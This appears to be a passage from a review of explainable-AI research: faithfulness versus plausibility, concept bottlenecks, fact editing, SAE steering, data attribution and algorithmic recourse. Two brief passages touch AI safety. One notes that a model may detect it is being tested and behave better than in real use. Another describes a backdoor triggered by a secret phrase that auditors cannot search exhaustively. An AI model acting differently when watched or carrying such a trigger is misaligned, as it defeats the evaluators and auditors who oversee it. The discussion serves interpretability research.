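Some of the metrics described earlier reward plausibility by comparing explanations with human ones, for example by measuring how much a heatmap overlaps with the tumour a doctor has outlined. *The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) argues that plausibility is the wrong goal even if the explanations are also faithful.

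One criticism of explainable AI starts from how people explain things to each other. Listeners usually assume that good reasons lead to good conclusions, so a weak explanation warns them that the conclusion may be wrong. If developers train a system to give convincing explanations for all its predictions, its mistakes will also come with convincing explanations, and users will lose that warning. Users who notice this may stop trusting the system altogether, and those who don't will accept its errors. A user who cannot spot the errors can at best be as accurate as the AI alone.

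One might reply that doctors need explanations they can understand, and that plausible explanations are easier to understand. In Jin and colleagues' own study of brain tumour grading, neurosurgeons preferred heatmaps that missed part of the relevant area to ones that included irrelevant areas, which they found confusing. Jin and colleagues respond that the form of the explanation is at fault. A heatmap shows which areas of the image influenced the model's output but not which features in those areas mattered. The doctor has to work that out herself, for example by recognising a bright area as tumour enhancement, a sign of a high-grade tumour. When the highlighted area is unexpected, she cannot do this. An explanation that named the feature would be clearer, whether or not it matched her own judgement.

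Jin and colleagues want explanations to be faithful and to be more plausible when the model is right than when it is wrong. These aims can conflict because a model may reach a wrong answer for reasons that look sensible, and a faithful explanation would then be plausible. A developer could make explanations look worse whenever the model was unsure, but this would only convey the model's confidence indirectly, and showing a confidence score would be simpler.

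### Evaluating explanations by their use

Almost all this evidence concerns people choosing an answer with an AI's help, but people also want explanations for other reasons. Liao and colleagues therefore propose choosing evaluation criteria according to how people will use the explanation. An engineer looking for a bug may insist on a faithful explanation even if it is long, while a lay person making a quick decision may accept a less exact one if it is short. For someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction, an explanation should also convey how uncertain the prediction is, and a simulatability test does not measure whether it does.

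Liao and colleagues surveyed XAI experts and crowd workers about which criteria matter for different uses of explanations. Asking for opinions makes it easy to cover many situations, but people may not know what will help them. In Cohen and colleagues' study, explanations made participants more confident about the visual puzzles but not more accurate. A survey can suggest what to test, but researchers still need to measure results, such as the number of planted bugs that engineers find.

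Haag's small average does not show whether explanations help in these other uses, because he included only classification tasks and left out studies in which people saw an explanation after finishing one task in order to do better on the next. An explanation might teach a trainee radiologist something that she later uses without the AI, and an experiment that measured only her accuracy while the AI was helping would miss it.

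### What human studies cannot show

A useful explanation need not be faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed with their imaginary punctuation-highlighting system. Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment raises the same problem with real explanations. The expert-written explanations came from an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, so they could not have described how ChatGPT-5 reached its answers. If they helped, it was by explaining the question. The AI's own explanations could have helped in the same way, so the accuracy of the people who read them is not evidence that the explanations describe the model's computation.

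A placebo group would rule out some misleading results. Sokol and Vogt mention an experiment at a photocopier in which people let a stranger go first after hearing a reason with no real content. Researchers could similarly show some participants an explanation taken from a different case. If it helped as much as the real explanation, the benefit would not come from the explanation's content. Even if the real explanation helped more, it might be a good argument about the task but a false account of the model.

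A correct explanation can also fail because of a confusing chart. Sokol and Vogt therefore want researchers to separately test the calculation behind an explanation with algorithmic checks and its presentation with user studies. They suggest that new counterfactual methods would need only algorithmic checks, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. That is hard to accept given Haag's results. He estimated that counterfactuals add −0.02 standard deviations to the effect of showing a prediction, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so it is still unclear whether they help or harm the decisions people make with them.

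## Whether an explanation can be used to change a model

Some people want an explanation so that they can repair the model. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier, for example, gave a developer reason to delete the message headers and retrain the classifier. She could do this because she knew what to change, had the authority to change it and could check the new classifier for side effects.

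### What to change, who may change it and what else changes

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that most XAI methods do not specify an object of control, the part of a system that someone can change in response to an explanation. This part might be a weight, a training example or a rule that blocks certain outputs. They argue that even when an explanation is informative, intervention is "ill-posed" until someone states what that part is, who may change it and how the change spreads.

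The loan example from earlier sections shows why all three matter. Each missed payment lowers the score by 4 points, and approval requires 20. Suppose an explanation persuades a manager that this penalty is too harsh. A loan officer could approve the rejected applicant anyway, which affects nobody else. A developer could instead halve the penalty, which raises her score from 13 to 15 and still leaves her without a loan. But the same change could raise the score of someone with a higher income and four missed payments from 16 to 24, enough for approval. The explanation is consistent with both responses and gives no reason to choose one over the other.

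Anyone can work out who gains from a change to a model with three weights, but nobody can do this for a large language model, where a change that stops unsafe text may also damage unrelated answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a "translation gap" between a request such as "have your LLM not output unsafe text" and the mechanical update that would achieve it. People also differ in what they can change. A developer may be able to alter parameters or training data, while a doctor may want to impose a safety rule but have no authority to retrain the model. Researchers in human-computer interaction have found that showing people how a system works without giving them control over it can frustrate them.

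Before an explanation can guide a repair, somebody has to specify who may act on it and what they can change. It is fair to object that this is too much to ask of the explanation method itself, since a method such as LIME has no information about who will read its output. An explanation can also be useful without a formal specification. The developer of the newsgroup classifier managed without a formal account of what she could change.

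The table lists four ways of turning an explanation into a change, which the rest of this section examines.

| Route | What changes | Who can do it | How far the change spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a concept | One intermediate value | A user of the model | One case |
| Editing a stored fact | Some of the weights | A developer with access to them | Every input that activates those weights |
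| Steering | Activations while the model runs | Whoever runs the model | Every output until someone switches it off |
| Curating data | The training set | A developer who can retrain | The whole model |

### What counts as actionable

Actionability is the extent to which an explanation leads to a specific decision or change that nobody would otherwise have made. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability work by this standard. They count an action only if its aim lies outside interpretability research, such as making a model safer or more accurate, so using one explanation to design a better explanation method does not qualify.

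They grade actionability along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely researchers describe the action. "Could inform safety research" is vague, while "delete the message headers and retrain" is concrete. Validation is the evidence that the action works. A developer could test the retrained newsgroup classifier on posts from another source to gather this evidence. Some research scores low on both dimensions but still turns out to matter. For example, a 2021 study described certain layers of a language model as a store of keys and values without recommending any action, and other researchers later used that description to develop methods for editing models.

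The definition requires that people would have acted differently without the explanation, which is a demanding condition. A developer might delete message headers as routine cleaning before training any text classifier, in which case LIME's explanation did not change what the developer did. Testing the condition requires comparing what people do with and without an explanation.

The definition also does not require the action to be good. In the earlier hiring example, the regulator gave a concrete order to remove sex from the model and would not have given it without the explanation. Only validation would reveal that the change made the decisions less fair.

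Even research intended to be actionable sometimes falls short. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, since conferences accept papers for a new method alone and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering".

### Correcting a concept

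A concept bottleneck model gives its users an object of control by design. The model first estimates a list of concepts that people have chosen, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone:

input → concepts → outcome

Koh and colleagues introduced the name "concept bottleneck model" in 2020 and tested the design on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the outcome was the severity of arthritis. Developers need training examples labeled with both the concepts and the outcome.

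Suppose the second stage calculates severity, on a scale from 0 to 4, as 1.5 × bone spurs + 2 × narrowing. Given an X-ray, the first stage assigns 0.2 to bone spurs and 0.9 to narrowing, so the severity is 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1. If a radiologist sees bone spurs in the X-ray and changes their value to 1, the severity rises to 3.3. She can do this without access to the weights or knowledge of machine learning. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made predictions significantly more accurate.

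The correction applies only to that X-ray, so the model will make the same mistake on the next one unless a developer collects the corrections and retrains it. In the basic design, changing one concept leaves the others unchanged, even concepts that usually occur together, such as bone spurs and narrowing.

A more serious problem is leakage, in which the concept values carry information about the outcome that isn't part of the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to it in 2021. It can arise because the first stage outputs a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than "yes" or "no".

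Suppose two patients both have bone spurs, but one has severe arthritis and the other a mild case. If developers train the two stages together, the first stage may output 0.8 for bone spurs in the severe case and 0.6 in the mild one, because the difference helps the second stage. The second stage might then calculate severity as 10 × (bone spurs − 0.5), which gives the right answers, 3 and 1. A radiologist sees that both patients have bone spurs and changes both values to 1. Both predictions become 5, which is off the scale. Her corrections are accurate, but they erase the difference that the second stage was using to calculate severity. This leakage also makes the model's explanation unfaithful, since a reader will assume that 0.8 describes only bone spurs.

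Developers can reduce leakage by rounding each concept to 0 or 1, or by training the second stage on the true concept labels so that it never learns to use small differences. Both remedies can reduce accuracy. When Koh and colleagues trained models to recognise 200 species of bird, their ordinary network misclassified about 17.5% of photographs. A bottleneck model misclassified about 20% when they trained its stages together and about 24% when they trained them separately. Leakage may not explain the whole gap between 20% and 24%, because a second stage trained on true labels was also never trained on the first stage's errors.

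Concept bottlenecks work best when experts can list in advance the concepts that decide the outcome. That is realistic for grading knee X-rays but not for a general-purpose language model, so researchers who want to change such a model usually look for the relevant part of it after training.

### Locating and editing a stored fact

If researchers could find where a language model stores a fact, they might be able to correct it there without changing anything else. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for such locations in 2022. The method compares three runs of the model.

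1. In the clean run, the model reads "The capital of Japan is" and gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.80.
2. In the corrupted run, researchers add noise to the numbers that represent "Japan", and the probability falls to 0.05.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activations at one layer and one word. The probability rises to 0.45.

The effect of that location is the restored probability minus the corrupted one, or 0.40. Researchers repeat the third run for every layer and word and average the results over many facts. Meng and colleagues found a strong effect in the middle layers at the last word of the subject, and concluded that the feed-forward blocks there, which process each word separately, help retrieve facts.

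They then edited the weights of one such block. Their method treats the block's weight matrix W as a store in which a pattern k for the subject (the key) retrieves a pattern Wk for what the model has learned about it (the value). To make k retrieve a new value v instead, a simplified version of the edit is:

new W = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. The edit also changes the values of other subjects whose patterns overlap with k. If another subject's pattern has the same length as k and an overlap of 0.3 with it, on a scale where identical patterns score 1, its value moves by 30% of the same change. The full method reduces this interference by accounting for the patterns that other text commonly produces.

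Researchers cannot judge an edit to a model's factual knowledge by testing it on one prompt. If they change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, it should give the new answer when someone rephrases the question, and it should still answer that the Louvre is in Paris. Ideally, it would also give directions to the tower from the Colosseum, but changing a single association may not achieve this.

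Causal tracing seems to supply what Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for, since it identifies particular weights to control. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether it identifies the right ones by editing facts at different layers and comparing the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer. For the usual task of replacing one fact with another, the tracing results did not show which layer was best to edit, and edits could succeed at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

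Hase and colleagues also tried other versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In one version, tracing results were related to how well the edit worked, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor. A developer would therefore have done better to skip tracing, test edits at each layer on a sample of facts, and use the layer that worked best.

This does not make causal tracing unfaithful. It measures whether restoring a layer's activations brings back the right answer, while someone editing the model needs to know whether changing a layer's weights can override that answer. Tracing can correctly identify where an answer originates without finding the only or easiest place to change it, because later layers could also alter the answer.

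The finding also weakens an argument Orgad and colleagues make for actionability, that applying an insight provides evidence that it reflects real model behaviour and not an artefact of the analysis. Meng and colleagues' edits worked, but edits elsewhere could also work, so this success is weak evidence about where the model stores facts. Orgad and colleagues deal with this problem through their criterion of specificity, which tests whether the chosen component explains the behaviour better than the alternatives and whether changing it leaves unrelated behaviour intact.

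### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a direction in the space of activations. If feature f has the direction w and its current strength is z, a developer can set its strength to α by changing the activations x to:

new x = x + (α − z) w

If the feature is correctly labeled "baseball", the model should start writing about baseball. Raising α makes the topic more prominent but eventually ruins the text.

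*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of controlling a model, including ordinary ones. It used two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of published SAE features. Most methods that need training used 144 generated examples per concept, half of them containing the concept.

To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and had another language model rate each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one of them makes the overall score zero. They used half the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

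They also tested detection, or how well each method recognises text that contains the concept. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with an instruction written by another model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
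| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat every other method at steering, and by more on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. SAEs did worse than steering with the difference between two averages, which needs no second network. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, came close to prompting on the smaller model but not on the larger one.

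Methods that score well in one column do not always score well in the other. A linear probe is among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose better SAE features, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 while the steering score fell slightly. As with causal tracing, this result suggests that finding where a model represents something is a different problem from controlling the model.

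Some of the SAEs' poor performance may be due to their labels. An automatic procedure generated them, and Wu and colleagues say it tends to produce labels about individual words and miss more abstract ideas. A feature with the wrong label will steer the model towards the wrong topic, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling features in another way. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. They scored each match with:

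match = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts with the tag in which the feature was active often enough to count, FP is the number of posts without the tag in which it was, and FN is the number of posts with the tag in which it was not. Their settings make c, the weight on false positives, about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts. Suppose a feature is active in 40 of 50 baseball posts and in 5 of the 4,950 other posts. An ordinary score, with c equal to 1, would be 0.84, but theirs is 0.57 because each false positive counts as much as ten false negatives. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

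These features steered Gemma-2-9B much better than Wu and colleagues had reported. On several forums they performed about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen got results close to those in AxBench when they chose features at random and kept the original labels, so the improvement came mainly from the choice of features and labels. The improvement also appeared at a layer and on forums that they had not used to tune their procedure. Dropping the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, which means that features chosen only for matching a topic often controlled it too.

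The new result makes SAEs look more useful, but it does not show that they match fine-tuning, because the LoRA scores came from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because a label like "baseball" is easier to follow than many automatic labels, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen say they also differ from AxBench in choosing a separate strength for each feature, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept as well.

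Wu and colleagues also addressed a different question from Jørgensen and Hansen. They started with a list of concepts and measured how well each method could produce them, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features with the clearest matches and measured how well those could steer the model. A developer who needs to suppress a particular behaviour may find that the SAE has no feature for it, and cannot choose an easier behaviour instead.

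Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products. They object to comparing it with prompting because developers train these models to follow prompts. That objection matters to a scientist who wants to know whether an SAE has found something real, but not to someone who just wants the model to write about baseball.

Prompting is not always better than steering. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, discusses work by the AI company Anthropic on whether Claude Sonnet, one of its language models, can detect when researchers are testing it. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use, and a prompt saying the situation is real could look like part of a test. Steering worked in this case, but the method was simple, and Nanda reports that it was more effective than more complex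 ones.

### Choosing the training data

Data attribution points to training examples, which developers can remove or relabel without understanding the network's internal computation. Retraining the model without each of a million examples in turn would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. If the model has parameters θ and was trained on n examples, removing example i changes the parameters by roughly:

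change in θ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on example i, and H describes how sharply the average error curves as the parameters change. A developer can then calculate how that change would affect the outcome she cares about.

For example, suppose a robot learns how hard to grip a cup by averaging four human demonstrations, with forces of 10, 10, 11 and 17 newtons, to get 12. With squared error, halved for convenience, H is 1 and the gradient for the last demonstration is 12 − 17 = −5, so the formula predicts that removing it would change the force by −1.25, to 10.75. The actual result would be 10.33, the average of the other three. The predicted change is in the right direction but too small, and in this example the error shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. With neural networks, the approximation can also fail because the error surface is far more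 complicated.

Orgad and colleagues list several uses of the technique. In 2017, Koh and Liang used it to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy, and in 2020 Han and colleagues used it to expose misleading patterns in training data. In 2025, Agia and colleagues estimated how much each human demonstration helped or harmed a robot's success at a task and discarded the harmful ones. They achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original demonstrations.

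That figure comes from a simulated benchmark, and how to interpret it depends on what the other 67% contained. A random third might have done nearly as well if many demonstrations were redundant. If many were clumsy, a person could have removed them by watching the recordings or sorting them by duration. The benefit of attribution is only what it adds beyond such simple filters.

Influence scores for single examples can also mislead a developer who removes many at once. If two identical demonstrations both teach the robot to drop the cup, removing either one may change little, so each gets a low score. Removing both would still solve the problem. The developer therefore has to fully retrain the model on the curated dataset to confirm that it helps. This takes a lot of compute for large models, but comparing the robot's success rates before and after gives a clear test.

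### Why compare with ordinary methods

Many studies compare explanation methods only with each other, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". In AxBench, SAE steering scored higher than linear probes (0.165 against 0.098) but did worse than prompting, so a comparison with probes alone would have made it look like a success. Orgad and colleagues therefore define actionability for this kind of work as the marginal leverage gained over simpler methods that do not require understanding the model's internals.

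Suppose a developer finds a feature linked to insults and suppresses it, and the share of insulting responses falls from 10% to 4%. If adding a line to the prompt would have lowered it to 3%, the explanation gave her no advantage on average. It may still have been worth the effort if suppressing the feature keeps working when users try to get around it and the prompt does not. The comparison has to cover side effects and the ways each method can fail, as well as the average result.

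Comparisons with ordinary methods also help show whether a result comes from the explanation's content or from the work that went into using it. A team that tries hundreds of features at twenty strengths may find a setting that works even if the labels mean little. Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs, in which some components stayed near random values, did about as well as ordinary ones at editing behaviour. Researchers should therefore tune the alternative method a similar amount. They should also compare the feature with random ones, as Jørgensen and Hansen did.

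Even a method that passes such a comparison faces practical barriers. Steering or editing a model requires access to its activations or weights, which companies seldom give for their most capable models, while anyone who can use a model can write a prompt.

### Bau's defence of curiosity

Some researchers think that demanding useful results could do harm by drawing attention away from basic questions. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to a proposal from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind that interpretability researchers should test their work on tasks tied to specific safety goals. Bau compares interpretability to Venetian glassmaking around 1600, when craftsmen already made spectacles. Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope, which impressed the Senate because it could reveal distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw moons orbiting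 Jupiter.

Bau's own laboratory does practical work on detecting deception in AI systems, but he considers research that expands human understanding the most important kind. He claims that AI gives people a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart, and that they should use it to investigate what thinking and meaning are, even if no application follows.

Many scientific discoveries have had uses nobody foresaw, including a few in interpretability. Orgad and colleagues credit the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism that lets language models continue patterns in their input, with influencing the design of Mamba, a newer type of network. But people remember scientists like Galileo because their research succeeded. These successes do not show how often research driven by curiosity leads nowhere, or whether researchers with a practical aim would have made the same discoveries.

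Other astronomers could check Galileo's claim that Jupiter had moons by looking through a telescope, but much interpretability research lacks a comparable check. The plausible explanations of random networks described earlier show how easily researchers can find patterns that did not come from training. A project driven by curiosity may not need to be useful, but it still needs a test that could prove its findings wrong. A reader of Bau's post objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to settle a debate about the planets. Bau agreed and revised the text.

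The two sides partly agree. Orgad and colleagues do not ask every project to produce an application, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's team, allows exploratory projects that start from curiosity if researchers later validate them on a practical task. Bau lists the work by Meng and colleagues on stored facts among research that asks fundamental questions, while Orgad and colleagues put the same work in their most actionable category. Hase and colleagues' result complicates both classifications, because the editing method worked even though the locating method was not a good guide to where to edit.

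### Krishnan's case for other means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a different objection, that people should not treat explanation as a goal. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises her argument that people want interpretable AI because they want it to be fair, reliable or respectful of privacy, so they should pursue those aims directly, using whatever works. Krishnan also argues that describing how a network reached its output does not justify that output, just as describing how someone's neurons fired does not justify her answer.

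According to Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Krishnan identifies three problems that people expect explanations to solve in medicine. Each has at least a partial solution that needs no explanation:

- A doctor needs a justification for accepting a recommendation. A record of how often the system has been right on similar patients can provide one.
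- She needs to know whether the system discriminates. An auditor can compare its error rates across groups of patients, or change a patient's recorded sex and run the system again.
- She needs to resolve disagreements between the system and her own judgement. She could order another test, or check which of them has usually been right in such cases.

*Trust in AI* (2022) makes a similar point with chess. People bet on experts because of their past results, without an explanation of the experts' reasoning, which only another expert could follow.

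Hatherley and colleagues accept that other methods can address these problems but deny that any single method, including explanation, is enough. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the system's output. The radiologists with maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, and resolving a disagreement with the system requires both. One favourable study does not outweigh Haag's much smaller average, but it shows that explanations can sometimes provide a benefit beyond that of the alternatives.

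Krishnan's approach works best when people can state what they want precisely enough to measure it. Doshi-Velez and Kim agree that explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem well and tested the system in real use, but they argue for it when the stated goal is incomplete. An auditor can compare approval rates for men and women because someone thought of that comparison, but she cannot test for a kind of unfairness that nobody has described yet. An explanation might draw her attention to it.

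Developers can also measure a problem without learning how to fix it. A test may show that a model gives worse medical advice to women without identifying the training examples responsible. The evidence partly supports Krishnan here, because developers can often fine-tune a model on better answers without knowing why the old ones were wrong. AxBench suggests that fine-tuning is the more effective method for simple changes of topic.

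Explanations seem harder to replace when someone has to show that a model lacks a dangerous behaviour. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads a secret phrase of five words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases, so an auditor cannot try them all, or infer from the model's good behaviour on some phrases how it would respond to the rest. Orgad and colleagues argue that ruling out such behaviour requires looking inside the model, but they acknowledge that verifying the absence of a dangerous mechanism is still largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

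## Whether an explanation can tell a person how to change a decision

A rejected loan applicant cannot change the lender's model, so she can only change her own circumstances or try to show that the decision was wrong. Advice such as "Earn $10,000 more and apply again" offers her recourse, a way to get a different decision.

Such advice can involve three separate claims, which Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, distinguish. The change would alter the model's output, the person can make it, and it would improve the real outcome that the model predicts. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and approves anyone who reaches $225,000. An applicant who is $25,000 short could consider three steps:

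| Step | Changes the decision? | Can she do it? | Makes repayment more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow $5,000 from family and pay it into her account | Yes | Probably | No, she has a new debt |
| Find a job that pays $25,000 more | Yes | Uncertain | Probably |
| Plan her household spending more carefully | Not directly | Yes | Probably |

The applicant needs a "yes" in the first two columns, while the lender cares most about the third. In medicine, the real outcome matters most. A model that predicts deaths in intensive care might rely partly on whether a patient received a drug that doctors give to the sickest patients. Deleting the drug from a patient's record would lower the predicted risk, but the patient could die if doctors actually withheld it.

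### How changing one feature affects others

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use this lending rule to show how a counterfactual explanation can be poor advice. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so her score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000. A counterfactual explanation is computed as if she could change her salary or her balance without affecting the other. The resulting target might therefore be a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

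In their example, however, people save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects the balance, such as an inheritance. Predicting the effect of a raise on this applicant takes three steps:

1. Work out U from her present figures: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set her salary to the new value, $85,000.
3. Recalculate her balance with the same U: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

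Her new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 points, so she needs a raise of $10,000, not $25,000. But the example ignores the time her balance would take to grow. If she reapplied on the day of her raise, her balance would still be $25,000 and her score only 210,000.

Recommending too large a raise is a milder mistake than recommending one that lowers her score. Suppose the better-paid jobs are in an expensive city, and her balance falls by 30 cents for every extra dollar she earns. A salary of $100,000 would then leave her with $17,500 in the bank and a score of 187,500, lower than before. The counterfactual would still be correct about the model, because someone with a $100,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank would get the loan. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example of a team that moves a rice paddy to higher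 ground to increase its predicted yield. If the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, the move may achieve nothing.

They prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual generally produces the described input only if those features affect no others. Raising the balance to $30,000 meets this condition, but raising the salary does not, because a higher salary also raises the balance. The applicant could keep her balance at $25,000 after a raise only by giving up her saving habit.

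Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input. This requires separating features that a person can change only indirectly from those that cannot change at all. A person cannot set her own credit score, for example, but it may rise when her savings do.

They tested the approach on the German Credit dataset. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was six years older. The recommendation from their method was to apply a year later for $800 less, which would also reduce the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort than acting on the counterfactual. Among 50 rejected applicants, acting on counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than following the method's recommendations with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on a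 causal diagram that the researchers assumed and equations they fitted to the data, so they do not show what would happen to real applicants.

### What causal knowledge the advice requires

To advise the applicant correctly, someone needs to know both the lender's rule and the equation linking her salary to her savings. The lender knows the rule, but the applicant probably knows better how much of a raise she would save. If the lender published the rule, she could do the calculation herself. If the rule were a neural network with hundreds of related features, neither of them could do it by hand.

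Experts can often draw a causal diagram showing that salary affects savings, but the diagram does not give the size of the effect. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that when changing one feature affects others, nobody without the true equations linking them can in general guarantee that a recommended change will reverse the decision. More data, even from a randomised experiment, would not remove this limit.

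Suppose researchers give raises to randomly chosen people. Without a raise, half of people have $20,000 in the bank and half have $30,000. With one, half have $25,000 and half have $35,000. Everyone may have gained $5,000, or those who would have had $20,000 may have ended up with $35,000 and those who would have had $30,000 with $25,000. The researchers cannot tell which happened, because they never see the same person both with and without a raise. An applicant who would have $30,000 without a raise gains $5,000 in the first case and loses $5,000 in the second. Records of people before and after a raise would help, but only if nothing else about their finances had changed.

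Karimi and colleagues' remedy is to consider many possible equations and recommend an action only if it meets this condition:

average predicted probability ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation

The lender approves anyone with a predicted probability of at least 0.5. The standard deviation measures how much the prediction varies across the possible equations, and γ sets the size of the safety margin. The researchers tested this on simulated loan data with seven features, for which they had written the true equations. The table shows how often the recommended action would have secured the loan.

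| How they estimated the equations | Linear lending model | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| One set of flexible curves | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Many possible curves, with a margin | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The single estimates probably failed because they recommended the smallest change that would reach the threshold, so a slight error could leave the applicant below it. The comparison gave them no safety margin, and adding one might have been enough to prevent many of the failures. All three methods also started from the correct causal diagram, which a real lender might not have.

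### What attributions reveal about changed inputs

People often read feature attributions as advice, assuming that if a feature has a positive score, more of it would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than guessing for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods have two properties:

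- They are complete in the narrow sense described earlier, so the attributions add up to the output minus a baseline, here the average output for a set of comparison cases.
- They are linear, which here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose two models score applicants only on the length of the loan they want. Half of the comparison applicants asked for 12 months and half for 60.

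| Length in months | 12 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 6 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Score from model B | 6 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

An applicant who asks for a 36-month loan scores 10 under either model, and the comparison cases average 6. By completeness, the loan length therefore has an attribution of 4 under both models, even though asking for 42 months would raise her score by six points under model A and lower it by six under model B.

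The theorem extends this example to any two ways a model might behave near an input. If someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a score would rise or fall, then:

chance of recognising a rise + chance of recognising a fall ≤ 1

Each chance is for the worst-case model of its kind. The two chances also add up to 1 for a coin toss, since it is right half the time in either case.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value and that some comparison cases lie outside the range of changes she is considering. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave in either way near her input and vary as needed elsewhere, as neural networks can. The failure occurs in the neighbourhood she asked about, whereas the failure in the "no free lunch" theorem might occur far from it.

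Because the theorem concerns the least favourable model, attributions could still work for the models people usually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted which direction increased the output. They also checked whether attributions identified the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, so these results are weaker evidence on whether a map can identify an important region.

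The theorem does not apply to linear models, although the sign of a Shapley value can still mislead. In the earlier loan example, income had a value of −10 even though more income raises the score, because the applicant earned $20,000 less than average. Dividing −10 by the income difference of −20, in thousands of dollars, gives the correct weight of 0.5. The theorem also does not apply to gradients if the change is small enough, since they measure the slope at the person's own input.

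For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. They prove that this method can detect whether a feature matters if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. For ten pixels that might form a watermark, about 20,000 runs would give at least a 90% chance of detecting the specified effect. The theorem also does not apply to counterfactual explanations, because the search for one includes checking the model's output at the suggested input. But the applicant usually cannot run the model, so she depends on the lender to run it.

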